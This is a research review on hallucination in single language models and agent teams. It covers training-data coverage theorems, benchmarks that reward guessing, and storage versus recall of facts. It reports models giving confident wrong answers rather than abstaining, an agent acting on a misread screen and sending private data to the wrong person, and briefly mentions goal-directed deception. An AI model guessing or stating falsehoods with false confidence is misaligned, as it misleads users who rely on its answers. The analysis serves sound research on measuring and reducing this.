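# Hallucination in teams of language-model agents: how far training-data coverage limits reliability

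## The claim and the terms it uses

Language models sometimes write plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A common explanation is that models do well on cases their training data cover but fail to generalise to other cases. Organisations have begun to run language models in teams whose members exchange messages and work on the same task, and the explanation extends easily to these teams. A team encounters more situations than a single model does, and if its members learned from much the same text, their training may have the same gaps.

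### Models, agents and teams

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Engineers fit the model to an enormous collection of documents. If x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of a document, fitting means changing the parameters to make the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) as large as possible, where p is the model's probability for the token that came next. The sum is calculated the same way whether a document is true or false. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

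Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers or actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic test, such as whether a program runs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a Gradient Institute report prepared with Australian government support, notes that a model often needs this kind of further training before it can work competently as an agent.

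An agent is a language model that acts in steps. Software around the model turns its output into actions (a web search, a click, an edit to a file) and feeds the results back as new input. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop formally. At step t, the surroundings are in a true state sₜ, which the agent cannot see in full. The agent works from a belief state bₜ, its running record of that state. It uses bₜ and its goal to form a plan, then uses the plan to choose an action. The surroundings change, and the agent receives an observation and updates its memory and belief state. A false belief about a task is a bₜ that disagrees with sₜ, and the word "belief" implies nothing about whether the agent has a mind.

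In an agent team, each member's input also includes messages from other members. Reid and colleagues describe several layouts. A central agent may split a job into parts and hand them to specialists. A loose group of agents may discuss a problem without a leader. Separate departments may each run a long-lived agent, and these agents interact when their work overlaps.

### What counts as a hallucination

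In this report, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported, including a false claim about the state of a task or the result of an action. Whether a statement is false depends on what it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but someone who studies factual questions might not. Liu, Gangal and colleagues therefore ask anyone who measures hallucination to specify the reference world that statements are checked against, which part of it the model can see, and which source takes priority in a conflict.

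Two of their examples show the ordinary cases. In one, a model makes a false statement by naming Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. In the other, a model receives an article about a company whose revenue missed analysts' expectations and contradicts its prompt by writing that the company exceeded them.

A false belief about a task is a different kind of error. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) put three agents into a text game with five rooms and five bombs, where each agent saw only the room it was in. Agents sometimes searched for a bomb that no longer needed defusing, or announced the order of a bomb's wires without having inspected it. The models were GPT-4 and ChatGPT, both now old. Li and colleagues attributed the errors to the agents' partial view and short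 memory, which held only the rules and the last two rounds, and not to the training data. When agents kept a written record of what they knew, GPT-4 teams finished in 12.3 rounds on average, compared with 28.3 without the record, over three trials in each condition.

An agent can also act on a falsehood without stating it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for hallucination in agents, describes an agent that has finished messaging one colleague, Mike, about his password and tries to open a chat with another, Mark. The click fails and the screen still shows Mike's chat, but the agent proceeds as if the chat had changed and sends Mark's information to Mike. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, those in which the agent acted on something fabricated or misread in its context. An agent that picks the wrong button only because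 it does not know the software has made a mistake, but has not hallucinated by their definition.

Abstention, meaning a refusal to answer or a plain "I don't know", does not count as hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. Of the 91 papers they audited from five major conferences, only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so. A published hallucination rate may therefore include answers in which the model expressed doubt.

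Several other failures resemble hallucination but need separate treatment. In deception, for example, a model might output a falsehood in pursuit of some goal even though the right answer was available to it, and filling a gap in its training data would not fix that. Reid and colleagues largely set deception aside because, they argued, most risks to organisations in mid-2025 came from models that were not capable enough.

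Poor coordination can make a team of agents fail at a task even when none of them states anything false. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a shop with three agents. One forecasts a surge in demand for retro game consoles. Based on this forecast, the inventory agent orders a large number at current prices, while the pricing agent raises the retail price by 250%. Each agent does its own job sensibly, but the price increase drives customers away as the consoles arrive.

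Errors copied from false training data are harder to distinguish because they may look just like guesses. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Large Model Based Agents*, list biased, outdated and fabricated material among the sources of hallucination, since models can replicate or even amplify it. In these cases the model has learned what the text contained, but the text was wrong, so more text of the same kind would reinforce the error.

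### Coverage and generalisation

Coverage is the extent to which training data contain the right answer to a case, or determine it by some stated rule. Generalisation is correctly answering cases that were not in the data. For example, a particular sum of two nine-digit numbers may never have appeared in print, but other sums illustrate the rule for addition, which determines the answer. No comparable rule gives the name of a village postmaster in 1931, so a model cannot work it out if the name is missing from the data.

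How much a data set covers therefore depends on which rules one allows, and a model may fail to learn a rule that the data supports. Later sections use several exact definitions of coverage and name each one when they use it.

A wrong answer is weak evidence of a gap in a model's knowledge, because the model may err on something it has learned. Kim and colleagues propose a test that repeats the question with different wording, instructions and token-sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The term comes from an old finding that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation and suspect that the information was absent from training or that the model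 learned it poorly. About ten rewordings are enough for fairly stable labels. Another rewording might still get the right answer, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how much knowledge the model cannot retrieve. The coverage explanation applies far more directly to confabulations than to semantic illusions.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the extension from single models to teams runs as follows.

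1. A fitted model is reliable where its training data determine the answer, and unreliable elsewhere.
2. Where the data do not determine the answer, the model tends to give a plausible one instead of abstaining.
3. A team meets combinations of actions and messages that the data cover more thinly than they cover single-agent cases.
4. The members of a team do not fill one another's gaps, because they share those gaps and pass errors on.

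If all four hold, the coverage of the training data limits how reliable a team can be.

Steps 1 and 2 are separate claims. A model with large gaps that always abstained when it reached one would be unhelpful, but it would not hallucinate. Mathematical lower bounds on how often certain fitted models must err assume the model gives an answer. Lin and colleagues claim something close to step 2 for agents, which is that an agent tends to respond with excessive confidence when it faces a planning problem beyond its knowledge.

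Step 3 begins with a count of joint actions, where a joint action is the combination of what all the agents do at one step. If each of n agents can choose among k actions, the team has kⁿ joint actions. Li and colleagues' bomb game allows nine actions per agent by their formula (five rooms to enter, three cutters to use, and inspection). Three agents therefore have 729 joint actions, and ten have about 3.5 billion, without counting messages. No collection of training text could hold an example of each. Whether the data are therefore too thin depends on how many combinations a learned rule can cover, as the rule for addition covers sums that nobody has printed.

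Step 4 combines two mechanisms that Reid and colleagues distinguish. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on the same model may all fail on the same input, even without communicating. In "conformity bias", an agent may adopt an error from other agents that it would not have made alone. Reid and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that voting or averaging across agents can sometimes correct individual mistakes, a possibility step 4 has to exclude.

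### Who argues this way

The Gradient Institute report comes closest to the whole argument. Reid and colleagues consider teams that a single organisation controls, and the first of the six failures they describe is the "cascading reliability failure", in which "brittle generalisation failures are propagated and reinforced across the network". Their example, again invented, is a manufacturer with four agents. The forecasting agent handles seasonal trends well but misreads a bar chart and reads 10.5K units as 105K. No agent questions the tenfold error. The purchasing agent places rush orders for materials, the planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states.

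The report supplies material for each step. On step 1, Reid and colleagues describe agents as "spiky", excellent at one task and poor at a related one that people would find easier, and as sensitive to small changes in wording. On step 2, they warn that an agent may make up missing details when it receives an ambiguous message. On step 3, they note that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents. On step 4, they point out that teams usually run on a single base model, and that even different models have overlapping training data and similar designs and methods of later training.

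Reid and colleagues, however, attribute brittleness to differences between how models and people acquire skills, rather than to particular gaps in the data. They also list two sources of unreliability that have little to do with coverage: agents lose track of instructions in long interactions, and random sampling makes them respond differently to identical inputs. The four steps make a stricter argument than theirs.

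The idea that errors pass between agents is older than their report. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (2024), an early survey, warned that one agent's hallucination could cascade when others accept it and pass it on. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a further stage, in which a local error becomes a false consensus as more agents repeat and endorse the unsupported claim.

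Surveys of agent hallucination identify a much wider range of causes than the four steps do. Lin and colleagues sort hallucinations by the stage of the loop at which they arise and name eighteen causes.

| Stage | Example in the survey | Some of the causes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Asked for a restaurant suitable for elderly guests, the agent picks one known for very spicy food | Vague goals; misuse of long contexts; confidence beyond the agent's knowledge |
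| Execution | The agent calls a travel tool that does not exist | Poor tool documentation; too little training on varied tool use; tools that change after training |
| Perception | A chair to the right of a bookshelf becomes a chair to the left | Faulty sensors; weak processing of images |
| Memory | Told to cancel tomorrow morning's meetings, the agent clears the whole day | Poor retrieval; summaries that drop details |
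| Communication | "Code review" turns into "cold review", then "gold review", then "old review" | False messages; mismatched protocols; outdated links between agents |

Only three of the eighteen causes explicitly involve training data: agents see too few examples of complex tool use in training, they learn from fixed data while tools change, and poor or unbalanced data make them worse at handling images and other inputs. Most of the others concern instructions, equipment, memory or the links between agents, and could affect an agent even if its training data were excellent.

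Wang and colleagues give the data more weight. They divide causes into data and knowledge, training and inference, and interactions among agents, and call biased or imperfect data and knowledge the primary cause. Much of what they list under data and knowledge is bad data, such as irrelevant labels, duplicates and falsehoods, rather than missing data. In the survey's discussion of attacks on agents, they cite a finding more directly relevant to teams, that language models lack exposure to social interaction during training and so generalise poorly in unfamiliar situations.

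## Rarely stated facts, and why models guess

The coverage explanation should work best for facts that can't be derived from a rule, such as people's birthdays. Most of the mathematical work on hallucination is about facts of this kind.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call these facts arbitrary, as opposed to systematic facts such as 572 < 120523. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good.

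### Estimating what the data leave out

Suppose a small collection of text contains 20 sentences that each give somebody's birthday. Eight are about Albert Einstein, five about Marie Curie, three about a local mayor, and one about each of four other people. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the next sentence from the same source will be about somebody new. The collection doesn't reveal this probability directly, but the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, approximates it by dividing the number of items that appear exactly once by the total number of observations. Here, four people appear once in 20 sentences, so the estimate is 4/20, or 20%.

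This works because a sentence removed at random can stand in for the next one to arrive. The removed sentence is about someone absent from the other 19 only if it is one of the four single mentions, which happens 20% of the time. The estimate is rough with 20 sentences, but for any source its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

Some facts appear only once, even in a collection as large as the web. Kalai and Vempala give the examples of public meeting minutes and unremarkable posts that nobody repeats. Developers also delete duplicates before training, which makes single appearances more common. When a few items are very common and many are rare, the fraction of distinct items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows.

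### A lower bound for calibrated models

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast was 30%. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole statements. Sort all possible statements into groups by the probability with which the model generates them. The model is calibrated if each group's total probability matches that group's share of real text. They proved that, with probability at least 99% over the choice of training data,

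hallucination rate ≥ once-only share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where the once-only share is the Good-Turing estimate and n is the number of training documents. With a million documents the last term is 0.7 of a percentage point. The term before it is tiny for statements like the one about the sandwich, because plausible false versions vastly outnumber true ones.

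If 20% of real statements are new relative to the training data, a calibrated model has to put about 20% of its probability on statements it has not seen. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model cannot tell which are true, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala give the hypothetical example of posts about who ate what, and where. If half of all such posts occur once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the posts of that kind that it writes.

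Most of the theorem's assumptions favour the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, the world does not change, and no user supplies a misleading prompt. The most important assumption is that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A looser version lets the likelihoods differ by a bounded factor and weakens the bound accordingly. The assumption is reasonable for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch. It fails when the data contain a clue, as when one twin's birthday nearly determines the other's, and it fails completely for arithmetic. The theorem therefore bounds how often a model will be wrong when it predicts text about facts that it cannot infer by generalising, and cannot show that models are bad at generalising.

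Invented references to books and articles were among the best-known hallucinations, but the bound does not explain them. Most titles appear many times in the training data, because authors list their work on web pages and CVs, and indexes copy the lists. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause, in which case the data contained the titles but the model did not retain them.

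### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and Vempala's main result had no place for a user's question or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both by comparing two tasks. The first is to generate a valid text. The second, which they call Is-It-Valid, is to look at a text and classify it as valid or erroneous. Any text generator can also do the second task, because software can look up the probability the model gives to a text and accept the text if that probability is high enough. A model whose probabilities make a poor classifier must also generate errors:

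err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts among all plausible ones.
- err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on a mixture that is half real text, all of it valid, and half errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
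- δ is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above that threshold and their share of real text.

The factor of two comes from comparing err with err_iiv on each side of the threshold. The classifier wrongly accepts any erroneous text to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Each such text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture and adds that much to err_iiv, but it adds more than 1/|E| to err, which is over twice as much. The classifier wrongly rejects valid texts at or below the threshold. If these make up a share m of real text, they add m/2 to err_iiv. If δ is small, the model also puts about m of its probability on texts at or below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of this can be on valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each. The rest is on errors.

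Training on next-word prediction tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same constant would improve the fit, so a model at an optimum has no such mismatch.

For arbitrary facts, the inequality leads to a bound based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model that has had only pretraining, the first round of fitting to text, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts three terms from the singleton rate: 2/364, since each question has 364 wrong dates; δ; and a sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, for N training examples. With δ at zero, the bound is about 19% for a billion examples but about 8% for a million, where the sampling term subtracts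 12 points. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible. The error rate weights each question by how often it comes up, so a model can always get Einstein's birthday right and still get a fifth of the questions wrong.

The same inequality covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. If the two models learned from similar text, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3's error did not come from a gap in the data and is a small counterexample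 to step 1.

### Experiments that vary the share of rare facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by building training sets with a known share of once-only facts. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training example was a line from the film database IMDb with six entries: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. By making some facts much more common than others before drawing 10,000 examples, they could move the once-only share from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, the proportion of generated lines that were false rose almost linearly, from about 0% to about 50%.

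A rise to 50% is consistent with the bound even though the once-only share reached 100%, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

Miao and Kearns then further trained four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 synthetic biographies with seven details each. The share of biographies that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when this share was lower, and they also learned faster.

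The bound allows a deliberately miscalibrated model to hallucinate less, and Miao and Kearns tested this by giving a few training examples extra weight. In the bigram models, extra weight on 312 of 5,000 examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases. In T5-Small, with a once-only share of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions then stayed about level, whereas without the repetition it kept improving slowly. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, early repetition reduced it by 8–10%, and repetition at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models. Most large language models today share GPT-2's basic design, so the 8–10% reduction is probably a better guide than the 40% one.

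Repeating facts in training does not teach a model new ones. It shifts probability towards statements the model has already learned well and away from uncertain ones, among which the model cannot distinguish facts mentioned once from plausible falsehoods. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may tend to bring up the repeated facts, and that heavy repetition might damage its ability to learn rules such as addition. Their experiments support the predicted link between rare facts and false statements, but they used models that are tiny by current standards and facts with a very regular form.

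### Statements outside the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used Kalai and Vempala's framework to ask whether a model could avoid hallucination entirely by giving up calibration, given that miscalibration can reduce it. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training statements are all true and any false statement must therefore come from outside them.

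The converse assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. At most K of the unseen statements are true, so each has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. A model that gives a nonzero probability to an unseen statement therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. If K is 1,000 and |U| is a million, this lower bound is 99.9%. Das and Srivastava call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination for this reason.

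They also bound the rate. In the example with 1,000 true statements, there is at least a 99% chance that 90% or more of the probability the model assigns to statements outside the training data falls on falsehoods. Allocating that probability differently does not help, because if the model spreads it over many unseen statements, most of them are false, and if it concentrates it on one, it has no basis for choosing a true one.

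Kalai and Vempala have a version of their bound with fewer assumptions, but its error term grows with the size of the training set, so for a large enough set it guarantees nothing. That left open the possibility that enough data might end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds on the falsehood rate, given the innovation rate, have no term for the number of training documents. Extra data can fill gaps, and a model may then innovate less. But the statements it still produces from outside the data remain mostly false, and a larger training set also brings new facts that appear only once.

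This result is limited because the framework excludes, by assumption, models that can innovate without hallucinating. A model that has learned addition, for example, can produce a correct sum that nobody has printed. Experiments are needed to show how well real models handle new combinations of known parts. In a modest test, Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, then had four language models judge whether the generated text could be a review. The researchers also judged about 900 of the texts themselves. The share of rejected texts closely tracked the innovation rate, but a garbled review is different from a false statement. Das and Srivastava also note that developers rarely release the training data of commercial models, so outsiders cannot measure innovation in them. They suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true might let a model keep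 innovating and hallucinate less.

### Why a deployed model need not guess

None of these results makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It uses a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Because people seldom answer that way in ordinary text, the system would be badly miscalibrated as a model of such text. The inequality would still hold because δ would be large. The bounds are at full strength only for a model that still imitates its training text closely.

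Later training usually moves a model away from close imitation. Kalai and Vempala describe developers as accepting worse calibration in exchange for fewer hallucinations, and cite OpenAI's figures showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The measure δ only compares a model's output with ordinary text, so a model that often abstains can be badly miscalibrated by that standard and still be right as often as its confidence implies when it does answer.

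Models sometimes guess even when they are told they can decline to answer. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The birthday's absence from the training data explains why the model could not answer correctly, but its tendency to answer anyway (step 2) needs another explanation.

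### What tests reward

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame hallucinations on the way developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave a little. In SWE-bench, one of the nine, models try to fix reported software bugs, and a wrong fix scores the same as admitting that they found no fix. Because developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by such scores, they may be selecting for guessing.

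Two OpenAI models with similar knowledge differed greatly in how often they guessed. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, gave wrong answers to 76.8% and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, gave wrong answers to 20.8% and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy therefore favours o4-mini. But when Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to make a best guess every time, accuracy was 20.2% for o4-mini and 21.8% for GPT-5-mini, so the two models could answer about equally many questions. This is good evidence for treating steps 1 and 2 as separate claims, since models with gaps in knowledge of about the same size had very different rates of false statements.

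Examiners have long discouraged guessing by subtracting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. An answer with probability c of being right then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain, and at 75% it makes no difference. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

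Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. To test this, they added a simple hallucination check to four leading models of the time. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table gives average scores without and with the check.

| Model | Plain accuracy, scoring rule not stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 point |
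|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in all four models, but a developer judging by plain accuracy alone would have rejected it every time. Stating the penalty also changed behaviour without any check. With a 1-point penalty for errors, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was left out of the question and 0.18 when it was included. The models were still overconfident. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

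These results show that common scoring rules can make a useful safeguard look harmful. They don't show how much of today's guessing comes from developers' pursuit of scores. Measuring that would require comparing otherwise identical models trained under different rules, and Kalai and colleagues trained none. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so an ordinary conversation gives a model little basis for deciding whether to guess. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI argues that a few extra tests of uncertainty will not be enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses.

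### Current models on a test that penalises errors

At least one prominent test now subtracts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no access to search or other tools and is told to answer only if confident. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A separate hallucination rate divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined. A model that knows very little can therefore have a low hallucination rate if it usually declines when it doesn't know the answer.

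When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, respectively.

Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that omits questions that had become too easy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, even though it was instructed to answer only if confident. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it did not get right, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, to 8%.

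The most knowledgeable model on this test thus guesses fairly often when it lacks the answer, while a model with far less capacity for facts rarely does. With a hallucination rate of 4% and the same accuracy, Fable 5.2 would be wrong on less than 1% of the questions. Its accuracy might fall, though, because a more cautious model also withholds some answers that would have been right. The score also depends on the penalty for errors. Fable 5.2's present answers would score about 43 if each error deducted 3 points, and about −29 if each deducted 9, which is worse than answering nothing.

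### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

A wrong answer on a test like this could mean either that the model never stored the fact or that it stored the fact but failed to recall it. To distinguish the two, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking each question eight times. One of the facts was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

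To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared, typically about 100 words, and had it either continue the text or answer a question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as where Oasis first played and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. They also compared each model with and without thinking, the intermediate text a model generates before its answer.

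Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. For GPT-5.2, recall failures made up more than 70% of the errors. Smaller models more often lacked the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion.

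If these results hold generally, most factual errors of large models involve facts that the models stored in training but could not produce when asked, so the coverage explanation does not account for them. In models optimised for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models had failed to recall directly, compared with 5–20% of facts they had not stored. None of the questions needed several steps of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model find a fact it already has.

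The definitions probably exaggerate the gap between storing facts and recalling them, but they don't create it. A model gets credit for storing a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but for knowing it only if it succeeds on all four questions. A model that can name the venue where Oasis first played, but can't name the band when given the venue, counts as failing to recall the fact. Reverse questions like the second one were harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. In multiple-choice form, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models, which suggests that they had stored the link in both directions.

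The recall account is closer to the coverage account than it first appears, because recall seems to depend partly on how rare a fact is. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored almost as many of the rare facts (94.5%) as of the popular ones (99.5%), but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, against 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Page views are a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data, but the pattern suggests that frequency still affects recall after a model has stored a fact. A single mention may be enough for a model to store a fact but not to recall it reliably.

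These findings also affect how to interpret the results of Kim and colleagues' rewording test. Calderon and colleagues found that the wording of a question made no significant difference. Rewording alone would therefore miss many stored facts, and the test would count the resulting errors as confabulations.

The recall account also has limits. Wikipedia is among the sources developers are most likely to train on, and even its obscure pages concern fairly prominent things. The birthdays, obituaries and meeting notes in the mathematical work are much closer to being mentioned only once, and nobody has shown that large models store those. The questions in AA-Omniscience also go beyond encyclopedia entries, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that accuracy on an earlier version rose strongly with size among models whose parameters are public. Larger models may also be better at recall,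 but in the Gemma family extra size mostly improved storage, so storage probably still limits performance on specialised facts.

Step 1 therefore needs a weaker form. A model can reliably answer a question about an arbitrary fact from its own parameters only if the fact was in its training data. Even then it often can't, because it may have stored the fact in a form it can reach only from some questions. More data or a larger model can help with facts that were never stored, and more thinking can help with stored facts that are out of reach. In both cases, it helps if an agent with tools looks the fact up, or if the model abstains when it can tell that it is unsure.

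## New combinations of familiar parts

A model that has never seen an arbitrary fact can only guess it. Step 1 is harder to judge when a rule connects the cases, because a model may have seen every part of a question without having seen the whole. Models often answer such questions correctly, so any limit that training data place on their reliability must lie beyond the training examples themselves. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) worked out where that limit lies for one kind of generalisation in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*.

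### Coverage by substitution

In pattern matching, as the term is used here, a learner swaps pieces of an input that have behaved alike in the training data. Suppose every input has three symbols, and two lookup tables with random entries determine the output. The first table turns the first two symbols into a colour. The second turns that colour and the third symbol into a letter. The learner sees the inputs and outputs of six examples, but never the colours.

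| Input | Hidden colour | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 x | red | P |
| B 2 x | red | P |
| A 1 y | red | Q |
| B 2 y | red | Q |
| A 1 z | red | R |
| C 1 x | blue | S |

The learner can work out the answer for B 2 z from the earlier examples. The pairs "A 1" and "B 2" have both appeared with x and with y, and the outputs matched each time, which suggests that the pairs are interchangeable. The learner can therefore replace "A 1" with "B 2" in the fifth example and answer R, which is correct.

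The same approach fails for C 1 z, even though "C 1" and z have both appeared before. "C 1" shares only one context, x, with another pair, and the two pairs have different outputs there. No swap is therefore justified, and the data don't show what the output for C 1 z should be.

The formal definition covers inputs of any fixed length. Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they have appeared in at least k shared contexts in the training data and the output was the same in every one. Chang and colleagues then describe a substitution graph whose points are all the possible inputs, with a line joining any two that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. An input is in the k-coverage of a data set if a chain of these lines connects it to a training example. B 2 z is in the 1-coverage and the 2-coverage of the six examples, but not in the 3-coverage, because "A 1" and "B 2" share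 only two contexts. C 1 z is in none of the three.

Coverage in this sense depends only on the data and the choice of k, so a researcher can calculate it before testing any model. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation inside k-coverage, so pattern matching stops at the boundary of coverage by definition. Experiments are needed to show how closely a trained model follows that boundary.

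### Small models trained on random tables

Their main experiment used the same two-step structure with 50 tokens, which gives 125,000 possible inputs. They made 70% of the entries in each table available for training, and drew the training examples at random from the about 61,000 inputs that used only those entries. The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but were trained from scratch on this task alone. They were tested on new combinations of table entries that had appeared in training, and separately on inputs that required at least one entry that had not.

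According to Chang and colleagues, 5,000 training examples were enough to put every question in the first test in the 1-coverage, so an ideal learner that needed only one shared context could have answered them all. GPT-2 needed more evidence. When they trained it on 10,000 examples and sorted the test questions by the highest k (the number of shared contexts required) at which each was still covered, accuracy rose with k. Accuracy improved early on questions with plenty of evidence, but still lagged on those with little evidence late in a run of 50,000 passes through the data.

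It may be reasonable to require repeated evidence. Each pair of first symbols has about 34 true equivalents among the available pairs and about 1,700 non-equivalents. In any one context, 1 in 50 of the non-equivalents, or about 34, will give the same output by chance. A single match is therefore about as likely to be a coincidence as a real equivalence. After two matches, the chance of a real equivalence is about 98%.

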